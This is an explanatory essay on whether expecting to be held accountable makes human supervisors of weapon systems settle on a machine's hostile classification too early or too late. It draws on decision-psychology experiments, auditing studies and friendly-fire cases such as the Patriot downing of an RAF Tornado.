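# Does accountability slow or hasten premature commitment in lethal-force decisions?

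## What do premature commitment and accountability mean in a decision to fire?

Many weapon systems carry software that classifies what their sensors detect. A hostile call is the software's classification of a person or object as an enemy or a threat. The supervisor is the person who can confirm the call, reject it or stop the attack. Supervisors generally know that somebody may question them afterwards, and psychologists have studied for decades how that expectation affects judgement. People who expect to justify themselves sometimes weigh evidence more carefully, but at other times they say what their judges want to hear or defend what they have already decided. Few of these studies involved weapons, and even fewer combined lethal force with time pressure and a machine's recommendation, so any answer about supervisors has to rely on related evidence.

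In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army crew was watching the radar of a Patriot, a ground-based missile-defence system, for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The system displayed a track heading straight at them as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew queried the track with IFF ("identification friend or foe", a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically) and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired and killed the two-man crew of a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had complied with their rules of engagement, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had held fire, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the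 Tornado as its flight path changed.

After the Tornado was shot down, a British board of inquiry and US Army investigators worked in parallel, using witness statements from both countries and the jet's data recorder. US Central Command concluded that the crew that shot it down had fired in perceived self-defence. It found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Future supervisors of autonomous weapons may leave fuller records, because rules approved by a US Senate panel would require the weapons to keep records of target-selection data and logic (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

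### Settling too early

Premature commitment means settling on one reading of a situation before using evidence that was available in time and could have changed that reading. A crew that decides in ten seconds has not committed prematurely if it used all the evidence available in that time. A supervisor with twenty minutes can commit prematurely by accepting the machine's reading at the start and spending the rest of the time looking for evidence to support it.

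Not every mistaken shot is premature. In 2009, the US Army Ranger platoon leader Ray Ramos was twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place. He authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos (2026) writes in *We Shot the Wrong People* that every available input pointed the same way. If so, he had no contrary evidence to neglect, although he thinks software that could flag contradictions might have changed the outcome.

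It is harder to judge whether the crew that shot down the Tornado committed prematurely. The aircraft's changing flight path would soon have given them contrary evidence, but they could not know that, and waiting could have killed them if the symbol had been right. The answer depends partly on how much of their minute remained when they fired, which the Ministry of Defence's summary does not include. Waiting would not have given them the wider picture of the airspace that would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft, because the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States.

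The opposite failure is decision inertia, in which a person keeps deliberating without learning anything new and commits to no option because every option looks bad. Avoiding premature commitment does not help a supervisor who falls into decision inertia instead.

People settle early partly because of the need for closure, the desire for any definite answer over continued uncertainty. Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, split this need into an urge to reach an answer as soon as possible, which they called seizing, and an urge to keep that answer as long as possible, which they called freezing. Some people have more of this need than others, but circumstances can raise it in anybody. *The Need for Closure*, an overview of the research, lists time pressure, fatigue and noise among these circumstances, and all three can occur in a command post under attack. *Motivated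 Thinking*, a review of how wishes shape reasoning, distinguishes wanting a specific conclusion from wanting a clear decision of any kind. A tired supervisor could therefore settle on "hostile" without wanting the target to be hostile, because it is the only answer available and would close the matter.

The order in which evidence arrives can also change the verdict. The primacy effect is the excess influence of evidence that arrives first. Anchoring is the tendency to adjust too little from a starting value or first suggestion. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, treated both as one process, in which a person becomes less aware of rival explanations and of evidence that does not fit. A supervisor faces both time pressure and fears about their own judgement. Kruglanski and Freund predicted that the first would strengthen this process and the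 second would weaken it.

A hostile call can easily be the first thing a supervisor learns about a track. It also suggests a conclusion rather than providing the data to reach one, so it could act both as early evidence and as an anchor. This is an inference from Kruglanski and Freund, who studied school students and teacher trainees on tasks unlike reading a radar: forming impressions of people and estimating numbers.

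The Tornado case has a complication that laboratory tasks of this kind lack. The Patriot recognised hostile missiles partly by the absence of an IFF reply. So when the crew's own query got no reply, that probably added little to the information already contained in the symbol, though it would have felt like a second piece of evidence.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. It produces commission errors, where people follow wrong advice, and omission errors, where they miss a problem because the machine gave no alert. The Patriot crew followed wrong advice, but it is less certain that this was automation bias, since they did make a check and had been trained to trust the system.

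### Answering for the shot

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify a judgement or action to others, with consequences if the justification fails. Researchers often use a weaker definition. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, an experiment on how people grade their own essays, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues defined accountability as expecting to explain, justify and defend the grades. Being thought a poor judge of one's own work is much less serious than facing a court martial, which limits what such experiments can show about decisions to fire.

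Accountability varies in three ways that matter here. The first is timing, since people may learn that they must justify themselves before they see the evidence and decide, or only afterwards. After-action scrutiny, meaning debriefing, investigation, discipline or prosecution, follows the use of force, but a supervisor who expects it is accountable before the decision. People can also start to expect scrutiny partway through an engagement. Someone who has already reported "hostile" over the radio, and only then thinks about the inquiry, has a position to defend while there is still time to change it.

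Audiences also differ in whether they are known. Here, an audience is known when the person being judged knows what the judges would prefer to hear. A supervisor who knows which lawyer will read the log, but not what that lawyer would have wanted, has an unknown audience. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, the psychologist Philip Tetlock singled out accountability before the decision, to a respected audience with unknown views, as a form that makes people more self-critical.

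People can be held accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Two men died in the Tornado, but the American investigators asked whether the Patriot crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement, and cleared them. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy jets over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected and survived. The Navy's investigators called the captain's decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both inquiries applied something close to a process test, and the less deadly mistake drew the harsher verdict. But both began because the outcome was bad. A supervisor who skips a check and happens to be right may never be investigated, so the outcome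 can determine who gets examined even when investigators judge the process.

The Gettysburg case also shows how many people a single decision may have to satisfy. It says nothing about hostile calls, since the jets carried the tag "unknown" and the published accounts mention no machine classifying them as hostile. But the audiences are all there:

- The commander. The Navy relieved the Gettysburg's captain of his post about a month later. Ramos's reckoning came faster: on hearing of the mistake, the platoon leader immediately told a commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.
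- The legal adviser. The carrier group's legal officer was watching the same picture that night and, as Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts, noticed friendly tracks where there was supposed to be an enemy cruise missile.
- Investigators, who produced 152 pages on the incident.
- Comrades. The aircrew resented what they saw as a lack of accountability. Those in the same room are an audience too, and the summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes.
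- The public, which read the pilot's account on social media months before the Navy released its report, with names and punishments blacked out.

These people may want different things. Pilots overhead are most at risk if a ship fires too readily, while the sailors aboard are most at risk if it waits. A supervisor may know both preferences but not which one the eventual judges will share.

### More evidence or a higher bar

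Four terms from the study of detection help distinguish the errors. A hit is confirming an attack on a target that is hostile. A false alarm is confirming an attack on a target that is not hostile, as happened with the Tornado. A miss is holding fire against a real threat. The threshold is the lowest probability that a target is hostile at which a supervisor is willing to confirm an attack.

"Accountability slows people down" can then mean that people demand more certainty before firing, or that they gather more evidence before deciding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the information on screen makes a track 80 per cent likely to be hostile. A supervisor with a threshold of 70 per cent confirms the attack, while a stricter colleague with a threshold of 90 holds fire. The colleague looks more careful but has examined no more evidence. Now suppose the more lenient supervisor first spends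 twenty seconds asking another radar crew what they see, and their answer lowers the probability to 30 per cent. The supervisor now holds fire too, even though the threshold is still 70.

Raising the threshold for firing reduces false alarms but increases misses. Good additional evidence can reduce both errors, but gathering it takes time, which may be what the crew has least of when a missile is incoming. Decision time alone doesn't distinguish a higher threshold from a search for more evidence, because a supervisor with a high threshold may simply watch until the evidence is strong enough. Premature commitment concerns how the supervisor uses evidence, so one who demands near-certainty can still commit prematurely by treating the machine's label as near-certain. Scrutiny could just as well lower the threshold, if the supervisor dreads answering for a missile that got through.

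### Approving and stopping

The effect of a delay depends on how the supervisor controls the weapon. In an approve arrangement, often called "human in the loop", the weapon fires only if the supervisor says yes. In a stop arrangement, often called "human on the loop", it fires unless the supervisor says no.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines categories that roughly match these. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though software may find, identify and prioritise candidates and point them out to the operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but is designed so that operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons from its special senior review, chiefly those defending bases, ships and vehicles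 against attacks too sudden or too numerous to handle one by one, which leave the least time for checking.

The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but US policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The categories may also change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a think-tank paper, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, and argues that the software choosing targets should itself count as a weapon system.

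Doing nothing has opposite effects in the two arrangements. The Patriot crew had to act in order to fire, so hesitation would have spared the Tornado. Under a stop arrangement, the same hesitation would have let the missile launch. It follows from logic, not experiment, that decision inertia produces misses when the supervisor must act to fire and false alarms when the supervisor must act to stop the launch. Premature commitment is also harder to see under a stop arrangement, because a supervisor who accepts the machine's reading too early takes no visible action.

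### Two predictions

On one view, accountability slows commitment. A supervisor who expects to be questioned asks whether another unit has seen this track, whether the IFF is working, and what else flies like this. Thinking of critics' objections before taking a position is called pre-emptive self-criticism. The supervisor would then treat the hostile call as one piece of evidence among several and use the remaining seconds to check it.

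The rival view is that accountability hastens commitment. A supervisor who expects questions looks for the answer that will be easiest to defend. The machine's answer is easy to defend because it is logged and the supervisor was trained to trust it. Agreeing is safer still if the commander is known to want threats dealt with quickly. Once the supervisor has said "hostile" aloud, they may spend the remaining time on defensive bolstering, which means justifying a position already taken. The Patriot crew was cleared after following a machine's wrong label, which shows that doing so can be defensible afterwards, though nothing in the published findings suggests that the crew were thinking about an inquiry during the minute they had to decide.

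Accountability could either slow or hasten premature commitment. *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* (Lerner and Tetlock, 2003) reviews the research on accountability and proposes a framework for when it reduces bias, has no effect, or increases bias. A test would give supervisors a report that contradicts an earlier hostile call while there is still time to use it. If accountability slows commitment, supervisors who expect to be questioned should be more likely to use the report than those who do not; if it hastens commitment, they should be less likely.

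## Does having to justify a judgement loosen the hold of early evidence?

A murder case is convenient for testing the influence of early evidence because an experimenter can reorder the facts without changing them. In 1983 Philip Tetlock had people read the evidence in a murder case, with either the incriminating or the exonerating evidence first, and judge the defendant's guilt. Some learned before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, some learned this only after reading, and the rest did not expect to justify it.

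Tetlock and Boettger (1989) recount in *Accountability* that people who did not expect to justify their judgements showed a primacy effect, giving too much weight to early evidence. The effect disappeared among people who knew before reading the evidence that they would have to justify themselves, and these people also remembered more of the evidence. People who learned this only after reading still showed the effect.

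The better recall helps to explain why timing mattered. Accountability seems to have changed how people took in the evidence, which it could not do once they had finished reading. If it had only made them more careful about what they said, it would not have improved their memory, and it should have worked just as well after the reading. The later evidence may also have lost force as people read it. Carlson and Russo, who studied mock juries, hypothesised that jurors interpret each new piece of evidence as favouring the side they currently prefer. Someone who had done this would look back over the file and find that most of it seemed to support their view.

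Tetlock's laboratory murder case had no known right answer, so he could show that the order of the evidence stopped mattering but not that people judged correctly. *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) used a task with right answers. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items of a personality test, then predicted their answers to 16 more. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate than those who answered anonymously, and their confidence better matched their accuracy. They also did better than participants who were told this only after seeing the first 16 answers.

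A certainty threshold works only if the supervisor's confidence roughly matches the evidence. A supervisor who requires 90 per cent certainty will still confirm too readily if they feel 95 per cent sure when the evidence supports only 70 per cent.

Readers of an essay tend to assume that the writer believes it, even when they know that somebody else chose the position. Tetlock also found, in 1985, that accountable readers were less prone to this mistake. A radar track can prompt a similar leap from behaviour to motive, as the Tornado's descent did. The idea that accountability would help here too is an inference, but in both cases the remedy is to ask what else could have produced the behaviour.

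### Judging against the clock

The three experiments by Kruglanski and Freund come closer to combat because they combined fear of evaluation with time pressure. The participants were 200 school pupils and 144 women training as teachers. Kruglanski (2004), in *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness*, reports that people forming an impression of somebody from a series of facts gave the early facts more weight under time pressure and less when they were accountable.

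In the anchoring experiment, people estimated combined probabilities. If five independent events each have a 90 per cent chance, the chance that all five happen is about 59 per cent, but people tend to start from 90 and come down too little. They make the opposite mistake when estimating the chance that at least one of several unlikely events happens. With five independent events at 10 per cent each, that chance is about 41 per cent, but people start from 10 and go up too little. Time pressure increased both errors, and accountability reduced them.

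Supervisors face the same kind of calculation, although nobody presents it to them as one. An identification might be correct only if the radar track is accurate, the IFF equipment works and the software has chosen the right category. If each of these is 90 per cent likely and they are independent, the identification is only 73 per cent likely to be correct.

The remaining experiment tested whether haste and fear of evaluation had the same effects on ethnic stereotypes, which people hold before they see any evidence about the individual. A supervisor might similarly assume that anything coming in fast and low from a certain direction is hostile.

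Kruglanski and Freund also predicted that time pressure would affect people who feared evaluation more than people who did not. If they are right, accountability helps least when people must decide quickly, as they often must in combat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early evidence has a pull of 10 on people who expect no evaluation and have plenty of time, and 12 on people who expect none but are in a hurry. Among people who do expect evaluation, the pull is 4 with plenty of time and 10 in a hurry. Expecting evaluation then reduces the pull by 6 when there is plenty of time, but by only 2 when there is not. Kruglanski's account gives the separate effects of time pressure and accountability, but not how much of accountability's benefit remained under time pressure.

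Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen (1985), in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, repeated the work on first impressions in three experiments, changing how they produced the haste and the fear. In one, they kept time pressure but replaced the fear of being evaluated with the worry that a mistaken judgement could harm the person being judged. Primacy was again stronger under time pressure and weaker when a mistake could do more harm. In the other two, participants gave either a single overall judgement or several separate ones, and primacy was stronger with the overall judgement.

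The version with harm to another person raises doubt about how much scrutiny adds. A supervisor who is afraid of killing a friendly pilot may already be as open to contrary evidence as fear can make them, so the prospect of an inquiry might change little. This inference assumes that the supervisor is thinking about the pilot. A crew who believe a missile is about to hit them also have their own survival to think about.

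Fatigue also makes people settle on a judgement early. Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996), in *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, compared students who had just sat a long final examination with students who had not. The tired students relied more on early information when forming an impression of someone, but the difference disappeared when the students were accountable for their impressions.

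Fatigue might have this effect because tired people cannot think any further or because they would rather not. Webster and colleagues considered both explanations and favoured the second. Their result fits it better, since having to justify an answer gives people a reason to make an effort but does not make them less tired. But students are only moderately tired after an examination, and a crew at the end of a night without sleep may have less capacity left for thought.

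The same experiment measured how much evidence people wanted. The students played a personnel manager and chose which documents to read about a job applicant, such as references and transcripts, knowing how many pages each contained. Tired students asked for fewer pages, and accountable students asked for more than unaccountable ones. Asking for more pages is better evidence of checking than a slower or more cautious verdict would be. Reading them took the students some effort, but they did not face a threat that got closer as they read, such as an approaching missile.

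A supervisor short of time also needs to ask for the right evidence. Kruglanski describes an experiment in which people tested whether somebody was an architect. Those with a high need for closure tended to ask about typical features of architects, such as creativity. Those whom the experimenters had motivated to avoid closure more often looked for features that would separate an architect from, say, a painter, who is also likely to be creative. Mathematical ability separates the two better. Similarly, "is it coming towards us?" is a poor question about a suspected missile if friendly jets also fly towards us to land. It may be much better to ask whether another radar followed it before it started to descend. The architect experiment did not manipulate accountability, so its relevance depends on Kruglanski's view that accountability lowers the need for closure.

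### Worthless details

People who try harder to use all the evidence can end up using irrelevant evidence too. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to predict another student's grade average. All were told that the student, Robert, studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some also read irrelevant facts, such as that Robert was cheerful and played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. Others read additional relevant facts that pointed either the same way as his study hours or the opposite way.

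Accountable students learned before they saw any of this that they would have to discuss their impressions in a taped interview. The others were assured that not even the experimenter would know their answers. Students who thought they knew nothing useful could predict 3.0, roughly the university's average. The table gives the average distance between the students' predictions and 3.0, so a larger number means a stronger conclusion.

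| What the students knew about Robert | Anonymous students | Accountable students |
|---|---:|---:|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Irrelevant facts weakened everybody's conclusions, which psychologists call the dilution effect, but they weakened the accountable students' conclusions about twice as much. Given study hours alone, accountable students made predictions about as strong as the anonymous students' predictions, and when further facts supported a strong conclusion, they made stronger ones, so they were not simply retreating to a safe middle answer. They responded more to added facts, relevant or not, and so treated tennis and cheerfulness almost as if these were real evidence against the study hours.

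Their written thoughts show how this happened. One student decided that Robert was cheerful because he was superficial, and so predicted poor grades, while another thought his occasional sport showed energy and predicted good ones. The accountable students were also slightly less confident in their predictions. In this case that was no improvement, because they had lost confidence in a fact they would have been right to trust.

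A second task, judging how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser, gave a similar result. Irrelevant facts moved judgements closer to the neutral answer, reducing the distance from 2.35 to 1.45 points among anonymous students and from 2.55 to 0.45 among accountable ones. The second result is not an independent replication because the same 160 students did both tasks, and each combination of conditions had only ten students.

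Tetlock and Boettger also gave a more charitable explanation. People seldom mention irrelevant things in ordinary conversation, so the students could reasonably assume that the experimenters had a reason for mentioning tennis. The same explanation may apply to a weapons console. Somebody chose each item on the display, so a supervisor could reasonably assume that each one matters.

The consequences for a supervisor depend on what they regard as normal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the supervisor confirms at 70 per cent and that one reliable cue makes a track 85 per cent likely to be hostile. On a day when most traffic is friendly, a few irrelevant details might lower the estimate to 60 per cent, and the supervisor would hold fire against a real threat. During a raid, when nearly everything in the air is hostile, irrelevant details could instead raise the estimate. If a reliable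 cue had reduced it to 40 per cent, they might bring it back up to 75, and the supervisor would fire on what was probably a friend. The experimenters supplied the students' neutral answer, so it is an inference that supervisors would drift towards their own idea of a normal track.

Loosening the hold of early evidence therefore helps only if the later evidence is informative. In Tetlock's murder case, both halves of the file were relevant. The Patriot crew's unanswered IFF query probably added little to the hostile symbol, and a conscientious supervisor could count the lack of reply twice because they were trying to use all the evidence.

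### Repeating the findings

The evidence that accountability reduces primacy is consistent, but it comes from a small group of researchers. Kruglanski and various co-workers carried out the 1983 experiments, the three replications of 1985 and the fatigue study. Tetlock's group supplied most of the rest.

Early evidence does not always determine the final judgement. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* describes a mock trial in which people who had seen only incriminating evidence leaned strongly towards guilt at the halfway point. After they had also seen the exonerating evidence, 32 per cent of them voted to convict, compared with 40 per cent of people who had seen the two kinds in a balanced order. The researchers had expected the early lean to harden, but the later evidence outweighed it without any need for accountability.

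For a supervisor, how jurors lean halfway through the case may matter more than how they finally vote. Jurors have to hear the whole case before they decide, but an engagement can end at any moment, and the person confirming it acts on what they believe at that point. Someone who would have changed their mind after seeing all the evidence can still fire too early.

Researchers in accounting have done most to test the dilution finding on people with relevant training. Auditors must pick out signs of error or fraud from files full of harmless detail, and they know that others will review their work. Perry (2015), in *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments*, found dilution in a survey of 149 auditors and other accountants, and reviews earlier experiments that found it too. What accountability does to it is much less clear:

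- Hoffman and Patton (1997) told some auditors that they might have to defend their answers to a panel of experienced colleagues. This did not increase dilution, but it did make them rate fraud as more likely.
- Glover (1997) crossed accountability with time pressure. Time pressure reduced dilution. Accountability had no significant effect, either alone or in combination with time pressure.
- Favere-Marchesi and Pincus (2006), in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, did find that accountability affected both how often dilution occurred and how large it was, this time among internal auditors.

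Experience may explain some of the disagreement. Perry also describes a 1999 experiment by Shelton in which irrelevant information swayed less experienced auditors but had no significant effect on managers and partners. If the same is true of weapons decisions, an experienced supervisor would be less likely than Tetlock and Boettger's students to be swayed by irrelevant details. However, Shelton did not vary accountability.

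Glover's study is the most useful of these for combat because it put trained people under both time pressure and accountability. It does not support the fear that accountability makes hurried people chase irrelevant details, and it presents time pressure more favourably than Kruglanski and Freund did. Glover thought that hurried auditors ignored irrelevant information and concentrated on what mattered. The two results are compatible because haste makes people use fewer cues, which helps if they ignore irrelevant details but harms them if they ignore a contrary report that arrives late. Glover measured the first effect, and Kruglanski and Freund measured the second.

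The amount of pressure probably matters too. Perry suggests that Glover's auditors were under only moderate stress, which can improve performance, and that heavier stress would have worsened it. Pietsch and Messier (2017) also conclude that time pressure can improve or damage judgement in accounting, depending on its level, the person and the task. They list "premature sign-off" among the harms, which in auditing means marking a step as complete without finishing it. Some auditors do this even though the profession has long worked under the expectation of review.

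### A minute instead of five

Tetlock and Boettger gave their students five minutes to think about each case and write down their thoughts before making a prediction. The Patriot crew had about a minute for everything. Pre-emptive self-criticism takes time, because a person has to think of an objection, find the evidence that bears on it and change their mind if necessary. How much of this a person can do in a minute or ten seconds is unknown. Training might shorten the process, because a crew that has rehearsed asking another unit about every doubtful track does not have to think of the question under attack. These experiments did not test whether the prospect of an inquiry would prompt a crew to ask it.

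The experiments establish causation. Tetlock and Boettger randomly assigned students to expect an interview or not, so that expectation, rather than a difference in character, explains why the students used the evidence differently. An inquiry into a real shooting cannot separate the effect of expecting questions from that of character, because it has no comparable crew who expected none.

Tetlock and Boettger compared accountable people with people whose answers nobody could trace. This also limits what their study shows about military practice, because no supervisor of a weapon is untraceable, and armed forces choose between more scrutiny and less. Favere-Marchesi and Pincus tested something closer to that choice by varying the level to which their auditors reported, and the differences were not significant. The evidence that some accountability is better than none is therefore much stronger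 than any evidence that a further layer of review would help.

Supervisors meet the condition on which Tetlock's result depended, since they know before a track appears that somebody may question them. But Tetlock's participants were told they would have to justify their judgements just before they read the file, so it was fresh in their minds, while a supervisor may have known it for years. That supervisor could have developed a habit of checking, or could have stopped thinking about being questioned until something goes wrong.

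Supervisors may also know what their questioners want to hear, whereas Tetlock linked self-criticism with audiences whose views were unknown. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with working advertising staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could instead lead people to emphasise whatever information their audience found acceptable.

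## When does accountability produce conformity or self-defence instead?

The people who judged Tetlock's murder case did not know which verdict their questioner preferred. People at work usually have some idea what their boss wants, and they often have to answer for something they have already done. Tetlock (1985) proposed a model that also covers these situations in his essay *The Neglected Social Context of Judgment and Choice*. He likened decision makers to politicians, and assumed that people want the approval of those they answer to and prefer to get it with little effort.

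If people know the audience's view and have not yet taken a position, the easiest course is to adopt that view. Tetlock called this the acceptability heuristic. If they don't know the audience's view, they criticise their own reasoning in advance to work out what a critic might object to. Once they have committed themselves, changing their minds would look weak, so they put their effort into justifying their position, which is called defensive bolstering. People can also combine these responses. For example, someone facing an unknown audience might guess its view and lean that way, but still think through the objections.

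The model could explain why findings on accountability conflict. A National Academies chapter lists experiments in which accountability improved judgement and others in which it made people more defensive, more willing to persist with a losing investment and easier to mislead with plausible but faulty reasoning.

### Liberal and conservative listeners

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested the whole model in one experiment, *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on new nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants expected to remain anonymous. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. The experimenters described this partner as consistently liberal or consistently conservative,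 or gave no description.

Some participants had five minutes to write down their thoughts before they marked their positions on rating scales. Others marked their positions first and wrote afterwards. All the accountable participants knew before they started that they would have to justify themselves.

Two scorers rated the written thoughts for complexity, from 1 to 7. A participant who called the death penalty barbaric and saw no argument for it scored 1. Another, torn between disgust at some crimes and worry about executing the innocent, scored 3. A score of 5 required connecting the considerations, such as by supporting execution only for especially vicious crimes and only where guilt was beyond doubt. Attitudes in the table are also on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers are more liberal.

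| Expected partner | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, position first | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (anonymous) | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

All three responses appeared. Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those expecting a liberal partner gave answers 0.69 points more liberal than the anonymous group's, and those expecting a conservative partner gave answers 0.43 points more conservative. Those who knew nothing about their partner gave answers close to the anonymous group's, but wrote the most complex thoughts of any group. Among people who took a position first, the accountable ones wrote simpler thoughts than the anonymous ones.

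The gain in complexity was modest. Even the most self-critical group averaged about 2, below the score of 3 given for clearly recognising two sides. The policy questions had no right answers, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether more complex thought led to better judgement.

The participants who took a position first are the most relevant to a supervisor. Like supervisors, they knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves, yet they still bolstered their position once they had marked the scale. Commitment alone did not have this effect, because anonymous participants wrote equally complex thoughts whether they wrote them before or after marking the scale. If weapons crews behave the same way, knowing about a possible inquiry helps only until the supervisor first says what the track is, which may be well before anybody fires. This inference is partly untested, because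 Tetlock and colleagues never gave committed participants new evidence to see whether they would change their minds.

People who had time to think conformed to their partner's attitudes, but people who answered straight away hardly did. This was surprising because Tetlock had described conformity as the lazy option, which implied that both groups would conform equally. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that people with time to think had shifted because they had tried to imagine how their partner saw each issue. When they adjusted statistically for how many liberal and conservative thoughts people had written, the shift shrank but did not vanish.

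This could mean that a supervisor with ten seconds to decide conforms less because there is too little time to imagine the commander's view. But the participants had only just heard about their partners. A supervisor who has served under the same commander for months may have worked out the commander's view long before the track appears, and so might need no extra time to conform.

The stakes were also very low. Accountable participants felt more nervous than anonymous ones (4.30 versus 3.11 on a seven-point scale), but they also reported having more fun, which is a very unlikely response to the prospect of an inquiry into a death. Participants with more social anxiety thought in more complex ways when they had not yet taken a position and did not know their partner's views. They thought in simpler ways once they had committed to a position and faced a conservative partner. So the people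 whom scrutiny makes most careful before they commit may also be the most defensive afterwards.

### Digging in before a sceptical board

Bolstering does more damage when a decision is going wrong and the person who made it can still commit more resources to it. Fox and Staw (1979) studied people in charge of a failing policy. According to Tetlock and colleagues, these people were most likely to commit further resources when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board of directors. Accountable decision makers also found it harder than unaccountable ones to write off what they had spent and admit a mistake.

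They knew the board had doubts, so the acceptability heuristic would have led them to drop the policy. But dropping it would have meant conceding that the board had been right about them, which is riskiest for someone whose job is insecure. So once people have committed themselves, knowing that an audience disapproves can push them further in the direction it dislikes.

The nearest equivalent to Fox and Staw's decision makers in an engagement is a supervisor who has confirmed a target as hostile and can still abort the attack, or who must decide whether to fire again. Aborting would suggest that the confirmation was wrong. A supervisor worried about their career might find it hardest to abort in front of a commander who already doubts them. The parallel is loose because Fox and Staw's decision makers could see that their policy was failing, while a supervisor may see no sign of a mistake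 until after the weapon has hit.

### Knowing what the audience wants

People do not always give a known audience what it wants, even before they have committed themselves. Quinn and Schlenker (2002) first used an exercise to focus participants on either getting along with others or being accurate. They then gave participants a business decision and told them that another member of their group favoured a particular solution, which was a poor one. Some participants expected to explain their decision to this person.

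Participants who were accountable and focused on accuracy resisted the poor solution and made better decisions than everybody else. The other groups conformed, including the people who were focused on accuracy but had nobody to answer to. Accountability therefore seems to have helped accuracy-focused people by giving them a reason to act on their own judgement, perhaps because they would have to explain it to someone who disagreed.

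Tetlock and colleagues' results contain a hint that disagreement with a known audience may also prompt some self-criticism. Their participants were mostly liberal, and those who expected a conservative partner and wrote their thoughts first mixed liberal and conservative thoughts as evenly as those who did not know their partner's views.

How far this would protect a supervisor is uncertain. A fellow group member has much less power than a commander, and the exercise only had to keep participants focused on one aim during a laboratory task. Supervisors want to identify the track correctly, but they also want the commander to think they are reliable, and they may find it hard to put that second aim aside under attack.

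Audiences can influence which evidence people trust as well as which answer they give. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising staff judged 12 advertisements privately, then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Accountable research and account staff gave the data more weight than their unaccountable colleagues, while accountable creative staff gave the data less weight. Both groups moved towards the way of deciding that their own departments respected. They also became more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. In Tetlock and Kim's personality task, by contrast, accountability had brought confidence closer to accuracy.

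By analogy, a supervisor who expects to be questioned might give a hostile call more weight if their unit prides itself on trusting its instruments, and less if it values seeing the target directly. In either case, the supervisor would feel more confident without having learned anything more about the track.

People can also believe that an audience wants something other than what it has been told to judge. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment on image concerns at work, workers followed an AI's recommendations less often and performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, even though they knew that evaluators had been told to consider only accuracy. Some of these workers later rated others and judged them in the way they had seemed to expect from evaluators, penalising three additional uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. A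 commander who announces that only correct identification matters may therefore fail to convince a crew that has seen people lose their careers over particular mistakes.

### Answering to people who disagree

When a supervisor's audiences want different things, no single position will please them all, so conforming is no longer an easy option. In *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, Green and colleagues (2000) created such a conflict over free trade. Participants read either strong arguments on both sides or strong arguments on one side and weak ones on the other. They then expected to remain anonymous, to justify their views to supporters of free trade, or to justify them to both supporters and opponents.

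The most complex thinking came from people who had read strong arguments on both sides and had to face both audiences. But participants also tried to avoid the decision by passing it to somebody else, putting it off or leaving the situation. They were willing to put more time and energy into avoiding it when the audiences disagreed.

*Conflictual Accountability* (Schillemans, Overman and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of the heads of government agencies in seven countries, with 496 complete responses. Nearly all the heads felt answerable to many bodies at once, but only about half thought these bodies wanted different things. Those who did put more emphasis on understanding all sides of an issue and met outside groups more often. They also reported that their ministries sent more senior people to meetings and asked for information more often.

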